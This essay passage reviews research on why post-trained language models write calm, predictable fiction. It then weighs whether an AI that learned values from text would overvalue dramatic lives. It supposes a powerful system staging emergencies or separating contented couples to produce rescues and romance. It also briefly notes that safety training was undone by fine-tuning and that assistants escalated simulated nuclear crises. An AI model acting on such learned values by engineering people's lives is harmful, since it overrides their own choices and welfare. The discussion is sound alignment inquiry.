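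Sui and colleagues scored 261 *New Yorker* stories, the two amateur collections that Li and colleagues used, and 320 stories by the top ten models on EQ-Bench, a public ranking of models' creative writing. The *New Yorker* stories averaged 0.765, Tell Me a Story 0.693, StoryStar 0.656 and the models 0.630. The gap widened towards the end. In the last fifth of a *New Yorker* story, 61% of the guesses still failed, compared with 22% for the models' stories. After a sentence that made the ending harder to guess, the score also fell faster in the models' stories, soon dropping to 23% of its peak, compared with 52% in *The New Yorker*'s.

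EQ-Bench's automated judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, ranked the stories differently. It scores stories on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 83.8 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 82.9, the *New Yorker* stories 78.6, and the two amateur collections 60.9 and 45.8. None of the criteria measures tension, so the judge did not favor stories for being flat. It rewarded polish and did not penalize stories that gave away their endings. The models' lead over *The New Yorker* was small, and the uncertainty ranges for the magazine and the top ten models just overlap.

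Language models may write alike, so a model guessing the endings could find another model's stories easier to predict than a human reader would. Sui and colleagues reply that they used separate models to write the stories and to guess and judge them, and that their method ranks the human collections sensibly. It is still unclear whether the gap between people and models is as wide for human readers. Five expert readers' ratings of tension followed the scores fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.66), but they rated only six stories, all generated by models.

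Unpredictability is also only part of tension. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that an incoherent story would be hard to predict too. 100-Endings does not count events, so a story with a stabbing on every page could score near zero if the stabbings were predictable.

### Taking turns with a person

People often write with a model instead of asking it for a whole story. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, paired each of 87 people, recruited from a university setting in Denmark, with one of four chatbots. The person and the chatbot took turns adding 25 to 30 words until each had written ten passages. The researchers scored each passage's valence by how close its meaning was to a set of positive words and how far it was from a set of negative ones.

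The models' passages averaged 0.004 and the people's −0.089. The difference is statistically significant but less than a quarter of the usual spread between passages. Models also followed their partner's mood more than people followed theirs, and people contributed more of the surprising turns.

The drift towards positive valence is an average over four models that differed widely. Qwen 2.5 had the highest valence at 0.154, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.085 and Llama 3.3 at −0.015. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged −0.219, which was more negative than the people overall. With only about 20 stories per model, some of these differences may be due to chance in which people wrote with which model. Fundal and Bizzoni also had no pairs of people writing together, so they can't tell how much valence would have risen with two human writers. Valence is also a poor measure of drama.

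### Where the calm comes from

Researchers have suggested several causes, but nobody has yet tested them by changing one part of post-training at a time. The Olmo results give some clues, because they show when each change happened.

People or programs that rate answers may favour conventional stories. Li and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring names, settings and jobs in models' stories to the preference data used in post-training, not to the pretraining corpus. Training a model to please a judge like the one behind EQ-Bench could similarly reduce tension, because the model would not lose points for letting readers guess the ending early. In Olmo, surprise and curiosity halved during preference training, which fits this account, but anger had mostly disappeared before then.

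Most of the anger disappeared at the imitation stage, though part of the change there came from the prompt. Li and colleagues checked this by giving the base model, in plain text, the instruction to continue the story. On the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction lowered the base model's emotional charge from 79.0% to 68.9%. Imitation training brought it down to 36.5%, so the instruction accounts for about a quarter of the full drop. In the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference.

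Harmlessness training teaches a model to refuse requests for things like harassment, extremism and instructions for self-harm. Rettberg and Wigers point out that many novels are about these subjects, and a model that learns to avoid them may avoid them in fiction too. Yi and colleagues likewise blamed safety training for the feeble villains that models play. Safety training could also explain the lack of romance in gpt-4o-mini's stories. Rettberg and Wigers note that 40% of 424 Hallmark films, which are American television romances, involve a heroine who returns to the small town where she grew up. The model may have got its plot from stories like these and lost the love affair through safety training, since one definition of toxic language that researchers use includes flirtation.

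But fear and sadness in Olmo's fiction both ended up above the human authors' level, so it doesn't look as though someone had removed everything dark. Cleaning the pretraining corpus is an even weaker explanation for Olmo, since the base model learned from the cleaned corpus and still wrote at least as much anger as people do.

The last stage, reward optimization for checkable answers, lowered emotional charge only slightly, from 22.0% to 20.7%. Other developers reward answers that a second model predicts people will like. This could change stories much more, but the Olmo experiment doesn't test it.

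Finally, the calm may be the assistant's own manner carried over into fiction. Li and colleagues suggest that the example answers contain a lot of practical prose whose style may spread to stories. This fits the timing, because a model first learns to sound like an assistant in the imitation stage. It also fits the emotions that went missing, since an assistant isn't supposed to sound annoyed, disgusted or confused. An assistant is also supposed to solve the user's problem within a single reply, and a writer with that habit would answer a story's big question almost as soon as it came up. My guess is that this carryover explains more of the loss of anger than harmlessness training does.

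### Hidden or gone

Post-training may remove the tendency toward melodrama that a model learned in pretraining, so that no request can bring it back, or it may only change what the model writes by default. If it only changes the default, the melodrama could return when a company trains the model further on its own material.

Comparing default outputs can't settle this, because either possibility would produce flat stories. That rules out the gpt-4o-mini stories and most of the Olmo results. The Olmo experiment does count against the simplest kind of masking, in which the model only needs a hint of the right genre. After reading 90% of a *New Yorker* story, with an instruction to keep its tone, the finished model still wrote endings with about half the emotional charge of the originals (19.5% against 39.5%). However, the instruction came in a chat format, which may be enough to bring out the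 assistant's manner. Li and colleagues gave the base model the assistant's instruction. Giving the finished model the bare story with no chat format would be a more useful test here, but they did not run it.

Better evidence comes from asking models for the missing quality. Sui and colleagues had three leading models study a published story and list seven of its turning points. The models then planned a new story, deciding what the reader would learn and what the writer would hold back at each turning point, and wrote it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of failed guesses in the last fifth of a story rose from 14% to 34%. It also rose for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, without a significant change in their EQ-Bench scores. The share for the *New Yorker* stories was still much higher, at 61%.

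So some of the ability to sustain tension survives post-training. How much of it came from the models is harder to say, because in some runs they were given a *New Yorker* story and could borrow its structure. In others they received only the title of a well-known story and had to rely on what they had learned about it in training. Sui and colleagues do not report the two kinds of run separately. They also had no access to the base versions of these models, so it is unknown whether post-training caused the remaining gap or the base models had it too.

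Prompting can show that a post-trained model is still able to write dramatic stories, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad. A stronger test would briefly retrain the model on a few hundred human stories, and do the same to a model pretrained without any fiction. If the first model learned to write angry and surprising scenes quickly and the second did not, post-training had only hidden the ability learned in pretraining. If both learned equally slowly, post-training had probably removed it. Researchers could run this test on Olmo, since its developers publish the model versions needed for half of it.

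Findings from outside fiction suggest that post-training probably masks a model's tendency toward drama rather than removing it. Training on a few harmless examples undid much of one model's safety training, and the effects of pretraining on writing about misbehaving AI persisted after post-training. Assistants have also escalated simulated nuclear crises, so post-training does not make a model mild in every setting. However, none of these findings concern romance or anger in stories, and no one has published a direct test of those.

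### Calm stories and quiet goods

Rettberg and Wigers describe gpt-4o-mini's stories as putting stability above change and tradition above growth. The stories contain little contentment, though, so this is weak evidence that the model learned to prize continuity and contentment in spite of its corpus. In them, one determined woman saves a dying town with a festival. These are still stories about heroism, with less danger, and like thrillers they leave out the ordinary years before and after.

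Olmo's figures support the same conclusion. If the finished model's stories were calmer because it favored companionship and affection, they should contain more of both. Sentences expressing warmth made up 5.6% of its *New Yorker* continuations, slightly less than the human authors' 6.4%. Neutral sentences, which could describe a happy breakfast or just a corridor, replaced most of the lost anger and surprise.

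The likely causes of these changes have little to do with judgments about what makes a life good. A model may leave out a beating because it learned that raters mark such scenes down, and it may tie up every plot by the last paragraph because it picked up that habit from answering practical questions. Writing a story also doesn't require choosing between a safe life and an eventful one for anyone. The same assistant could write a gentle story about a woman who moves back to her home town, then advise a real woman in the same position that she would be wasting her life there.

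## Whether learned values would favour dramatic lives over quiet ones

A woman can ignore a chatbot that tells her she is wasting her life in her home town, but she would have less choice if it also ran the town. Suppose that a very capable AI system, unlike any that exists today, keeps people fed, healthy and alive, and also arranges much of their lives, including where they live, whom they meet, what work they do and what dangers they face. It aims to make their lives go well, but it learned what a good human life is from text. The worry is that such a system would give people the kind of dramatic lives that are interesting to read about.

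The argument behind the worry has five premises:

1. The system gets its picture of human good mainly from writing.
2. Writers overrepresent dramatic goods and harms and leave out most quiet ones.
3. The more writers dwell on a kind of good, the more the system values it.
4. Nothing later in the system's training, and nobody affected by its decisions, corrects the excess.
5. The system has enough power to arrange people's lives according to its picture.

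Anyone who accepts all five should expect the system to fill people's lives with more rescues, passions and perils than are good for them.

The evidence for the second premise is strong for murder but weaker for dramatic goods, because nobody has counted how much more often characters in novels fall in love or get rescued than real people do. The fourth premise is doubtful for today's models, since post-training already makes their stories calmer, though it may not change what they value. The argument depends most on the third premise, and whether that premise holds depends on which of at least four possible ways a learner gets values from text.

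### From text to values

The crudest learner counts mentions and treats the count as a measure of importance. On web text from 2006, it would rank murdering above breathing, so it also needs some way to tell good events from bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rates a rescue five times as good as a contented breakfast, which may be about right, and that its corpus has 100 rescues for every contented breakfast. If it multiplies the two figures, it will value rescues 500 times as much as contented breakfasts. It would also give murder far more weight than the risk justifies. A language model could drift towards this behaviour without anyone intending it if it came to associate "a good life" with whatever writers most often put near those words.

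A cleverer learner infers the aims that would explain people's actions. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell's proposals for machines that learn human preferences draw on the same idea. From a thriller in which a woman runs from a killer, this learner concludes that she wants to live. A hundred more thrillers would make it surer of that, but would give it no reason to think she wants more danger. Odysseus fights monsters because he is trying to get home to his wife. Characters in danger nearly always want it to end, so this kind of learner can learn a lot about the value of a quiet life from dramatic text. This is probably the best reply to the worry that learned values would favour dramatic lives.

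This reply is incomplete, because characters do what suits the author. A family that moved out on the first night would end the ghost story, so the family stays. A learner that took this choice at face value would conclude that people care more about staying in a haunted house than about their children's safety. To avoid this mistake, it would have to allow for the author's reasons, as Russell expects a well-designed machine to do. Books also tend to end soon after the danger does. Odysseus's actions show how much he wants to get home, but very little about how much he values each year there once he is back.

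*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports another objection, from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz. They argue that inferring rewards from behaviour is not enough to learn norms that depend on earlier events, unless the learner's description of each moment includes the relevant history. For example, whether someone may ride off on a bicycle depends on whether the owner lent it to him an hour ago.

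An early attempt to teach machines values from stories largely avoided the problem of drama, perhaps without meaning to. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology hypothesised that a machine able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. Their system, Quixote, learned acceptable sequences of events, according to Georgia Tech's announcement. One of their examples was a robot sent to collect a prescription as fast as possible, which might grab the medicine and run. To prevent this, Riedl and Harrison built a plot graph, an outline of the events in a situation and their order, and used it to reward a learning program for waiting in line and paying, as the people in the stories did.

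Members of the public wrote these crowdsourced stories on request. People asked to describe a trip to the pharmacy mostly describe queuing and paying, whereas a plot graph built from crime films would include hold-ups. Riedl and Harrison's work, which they called preliminary, therefore gives some support to the idea that stories carry values, but only for stories written to order about ordinary errands. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds that stories may not be detailed enough to teach something like driving a car.

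A learner could also ignore the events and look for passages where people say what matters to them. These passages often favour quiet goods. People wish each other good health at New Year, and in wartime they write that they want peace. Writers often make the same judgement in their endings, where the soldier goes back to his farm and the couple live happily ever after. Even tragedies depend on it. The deaths of Romeo and Juliet are sad partly because they might have had a long marriage.

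People are also selective about what they praise. Towns put up statues of generals more often than of the people who dug the drains, and medal citations usually describe the events of a single day. Statements about what people value tend to show which of two things they prefer, but not by how much. Nearly everyone says that peace is better than war, but few people write down how many uneventful years they would give up for one great love. A learner could therefore rank everything correctly and still misjudge how much of one thing people would trade for another.

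The most misleading method is to treat what people choose to read as what they want to happen. A woman who buys twelve murder mysteries a year prefers reading them to reading the other books on the shelf. Her purchases are not evidence of whether she would like a murder in her street, and the lock on her front door is better evidence about that. A learner that inferred she would like one would be applying a preference between books to the events inside them. Developers could easily make this mistake, since companies have enormous records of what people click on and very few of how their lives went.

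Today's assistants learn from all of this evidence. Pretraining includes stories, praise and popular books, while post-training relies mostly on explicit judgements (ratings and written guidelines). An assistant trained this way has more reason to rank health and peace highly than a learner that counted mentions would. But raters can also rate an answer higher because it was exciting to read, and nobody has traced a model's view of the good life back to one kind of evidence.

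### Goods that need harms

Overvaluing some dramatic goods, such as football finals, would do little damage, because a system would only hold too many of them. Rescue is different, because nobody can be rescued without first being in danger. Forgiveness likewise needs a wrong, and recovery needs an illness. A system that placed too much value on rescues for their own sake would have a reason to leave some dangers in place and, if rescues became rare, to stage emergencies.

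In many novels, most of the romance comes before the wedding. A system trained on them could learn to value courtship above companionship, which would give it a reason to separate contented couples so that each partner could start again with someone new.

The following example compares two worlds with the same number of people. All the weights are invented.

| | Safe world | Perilous world |
|---|---|---|
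| Quiet goods | 100 | 80 |
| Heroism | 5 | 40 |
| Dramatic harms | −5 | −45 |
| **Total with the right weights** | 100 | 75 |
| **Total with heroism counted double** | 105 | 115 |
| **Total with heroism and harms both counted double** | 100 | 70 |

With the right weights, the safe world is better by 25 points. Doubling the weight on heroism adds 5 points to the safe world and 40 to the perilous one, which puts the perilous world ahead by 10. In this example, the choice flips once heroism gets a little over 1.7 times its correct weight. Newspapers overrepresent homicide by far more than that, so if heroism were overrepresented to a similar degree, a learner would need to absorb only a small part of that bias to choose the perilous world.

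The last row of the table weakens the worry that learned values would favour dramatic lives. Writers overrepresent disasters as well as rescues, and a learner that doubled both would prefer the safe world by 30 points, which is more than it should. This is because the harms in the perilous world outweigh the heroism they make possible. Unless the heroism is worth more than the harm, a learner would be pushed towards danger only if it overweighted dramatic goods more than dramatic harms. Adventure stories might teach it to do so, since the hero nearly always survives and readers barely notice the deaths of minor characters. Crime reporting would probably have the opposite effect.

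It is also debatable whether heroism has any value of its own. If a firefighter's courage is good only because it saves a child, then a fire followed by a rescue leaves her worse off than no fire, because she has lost her house. More generally, the philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that if the value of a means counted on top of the value of its end, people would have to pursue their ends in as roundabout a way as possible. Still, most people admire courage for itself, and many would think less of a world in which no one ever needed it.

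### Whether quiet lives are enough

In the 1890s, the American psychologist and philosopher William James spent a week at Chautauqua, a lakeside assembly ground in New York State that offered lectures, concerts and sport. He described the visit in "What Makes a Life Significant", the last lecture in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899). Chautauqua had model schools and a chorus of 700 voices, and no poverty, crime or police. James was enchanted, but he was astonished to feel relieved when he left. He had found the place too tame, and caught himself wishing for something "primordial and savage", even if it were as bad as a massacre. This puzzled him, because Chautauqua had achieved on a small scale the "security, intelligence, humanity, and order" that he took to be civilisation's ideals.

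On the train to Buffalo, James saw a man working at the edge of a very high iron framework and realised that he had been looking at life as a remote spectator. He had overlooked the courage in mines, on freight trains and in the fields because it didn't resemble the heroism in romances. The struggle he had found lacking at Chautauqua was the kind that excites "the looker-on at life", so his reaction there doesn't by itself show that people need danger. A learner that knows life only from text is much more of a looker-on than James was.

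James did not think hard and dangerous work was enough either. He quoted Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer and described the men's lives as "hard, barren, hopeless". He concluded that a life is significant if it combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it, and he thought this could happen anywhere, including at Chautauqua. Such a life takes effort, and presumably some risk of failure, but not an enemy. He also limited the claim to the kind of significance that other people can recognise, and allowed that someone could have inner joy without it.

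In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who run the World State, defends a society that has chosen stability. He says nobody there could write anything like *Othello*, because tragedies need social instability, and people there are happy and never want what they can't get. He acknowledges that the society has sacrificed art and science. Storgy's study guide suggests that the reader has no straightforward counter-argument, only a vague sense of having lost something irreplaceable. One counter-argument is that Mond's society has also got rid of many of the goods of a quiet life. Its citizens have no parents, marriages or children of their own, and they take a drug when they feel low, so the novel is a stronger case against sedation than against contentment.

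George Orwell suspected that part of the problem was the difficulty of describing happiness. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published in *Tribune* in December 1943 under the name John Freeman, he argued that nobody would want to live in the utopias of H. G. Wells, William Morris and Jonathan Swift, and that writers had done much better with hell than with heaven. He thought the Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* do seem happy, because for once they have enough to eat. He concluded that people seem unable to describe happiness, or perhaps even to imagine it, except by contrast. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness means not having toothache.

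A learner trained on books would keep finding happy families set against poverty, and might conclude that hunger was an ingredient of their happiness. That conclusion would be wrong if happiness depends on contrast only in books, but right if real happiness does too. Orwell's evidence is almost all literary, so it bears mainly on what writers can describe. He took seriously the possibility that real happiness depends on contrast, but he still did not want to keep the hunger. He wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable. He thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, and that happiness might only be a by-product.

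The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up Orwell's puzzle in *Serious Stories* (2009). He argues that the criteria for the best story differ from those for the best life. As a child he couldn't write fiction, because he made things go well for his characters, as he would have wanted in real life. He points out that people can go for years without an assassin shooting at them, and their lives don't seem emptier. He repeats a rule among writers that stories have to exaggerate every feeling to reach the reader. He suggests that intense pain is easier to produce than intense pleasure, so perhaps the great stories are tragedies because "happiness can't shout loud enough". If so, fiction's tilt towards tragedy would have a cause unrelated to what people need.

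Yudkowsky finds stories in which everything goes right almost unbearable to read, and he wonders whether a life like that would be unbearable too. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed abolishing suffering, but Yudkowsky leans towards a "path of courage", which would make people stronger and remove only the kinds of pain that destroy them. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, but "no broken people". He admits that he may prefer this only because it is a smaller change. He also suggests that stories may need striving but not pain, which is close to James's view.

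Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* argues that events get part of their value from their place in a whole life, so their order might matter. It compares two lives that contain equal amounts of well-being, added up moment by moment. One starts with a deprived childhood and improves until it ends in a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and ends in a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better, which means that the value of a life is not the sum of its moments. He specifies that it is "the story of a better life", not a better story to tell. In his view, ten troubled years of marriage are less of a blot on a life if they lead to happiness with the same person than if they end in divorce and a happy second marriage, even if the two lives are equally good from day to day.

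Velleman's argument does not support giving everyone a deprived childhood so that their lives can improve, though a system that applied it too eagerly might do this. He compares two lives with equal totals of well-being, which leaves open whether a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that is good throughout. He says that learning from a misfortune redeems it, so that it no longer mars the life as it did, but he does not say that the person ends up better off than if it had never happened. He does think that years of struggle can make a later success worth more, which gives a system some reason to let people struggle. The struggle need not be dramatic, though, since someone who spends thirty years learning to grow better roses also has an improving life.

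Some philosophers reject the narrative view. A chapter by another philosopher, also titled *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a life is the good in it minus the bad, and that narrative matters only when it affects what the person experiences. Galen Strawson goes further in *Against Narrativity* (2004), rejecting both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to. In his view, some people are deeply non-narrative, and there are good non-narrative ways to live. Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson's position is not a valid alternative to the narrative account of the self. If Strawson is right, text may be an especially poor guide to what is good for non-narrative people, because they are presumably less likely to write memoirs.

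### A system that provides only calm

A system that learned its values from text could also make the opposite mistake and provide nothing but calm lives. If it gave too much weight to murders and accidents, it might keep children indoors and close mountains to climbers. It might also pick up the habits of current chatbots, which tend to write stories that settle every quarrel quickly, or copy the utopias that Orwell complained about. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that authors fail to invent attractive utopias partly because they try to make them comforting and safe, whereas a better future would make people today uncomfortable.

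Too much calm might be harder to detect than too much danger. People would object to staged floods, at least if they found out, but the citizens in *Brave New World* accept their lives because the World State has shaped what they want. A system that checked its work by asking them whether they were satisfied would miss the problem.

In the same lecture, James suggests a rule that would limit both mistakes. He thinks people should begin by letting others be happy in whatever odd way suits them, unless it leads them to interfere violently with anyone else. Under that rule, one person could climb mountains and another could grow beans, and the system wouldn't need to compare the value of the two lives. It would still need weights to decide how much to spend on mountain rescue, what risks to allow children, and which options to show people who are making a choice.

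### Asking models about lives

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares how language models rank or design whole human lives with what people would choose. Some recent work comes close, and one finding suggests that models may favour calm lives too much. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' estimates of people's life satisfaction with survey data. In the survey, people who felt free were more satisfied with their lives, but all four models gave this too little weight. Three of the four gave too much weight to education. These are mistaken beliefs about what satisfies people, not values, but a system that acted on them would give up people's freedom too readily.

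*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested how well six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, could guess the life satisfaction of World Values Survey respondents, on a scale from 1 to 10, from their profiles. The guesses varied much less than the real answers, but largely preserved the differences linked to people's social and economic position.

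Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would be less spread out than people's actual answers, because a profile doesn't contain everything that affects how satisfied someone is. If the profiles account for a quarter of the variance in people's answers, the best possible guesses will have only half the standard deviation of the answers. The narrower spread alone therefore doesn't show that models imagine human lives as less extreme than they are.

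*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores models on seven aspects of a good life: character, relationships, faith, finance, happiness, meaning and health. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall among the closed models, at 72%, with 80% on health, 63% on happiness and 25% on faith. Several of these aspects fit a quiet life, but separate scores don't show how much health a model would give up for adventure.

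*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) comes closer to comparing a striking record with a steady one. Ten models and 25 participants judged which of two people was morally better based on their past actions. In five comparisons, one person had an action rated +2 and another rated −1, while the other person had two rated +1. On these five, the participants' agreement with the models' choices was not reliably different from an even split. But the question was who was the better person, which can differ from who had the better life.

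Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026, *AI Revealed Preferences*) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models tended to prefer explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the models' training objectives could not explain many of these preferences, including one for leisure. This gives some support to the idea that a system could acquire values nobody intended. However, these preferences concern the models' own work, and a model that would rather explain entropy than discuss a marriage may still give good advice about the marriage.

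Researchers could test this directly by writing 200 pairs of short biographies, one of an eventful life and one of a quiet life, and asking a model which would make the better novel and which person had the better life. The biographies would include how everything turned out, so that mistaken beliefs about risk couldn't affect the answers. The researchers would put the same questions to people who had time to think, and compare the model's answers with the whole range of human answers, because people disagree about how much adventure a good life needs. If the model nearly always picked the same biography for both questions and people did not, it would be treating the better story as the better life. The researchers could also ask the model to plan an ordinary year for someone and count the emergencies in the plan.
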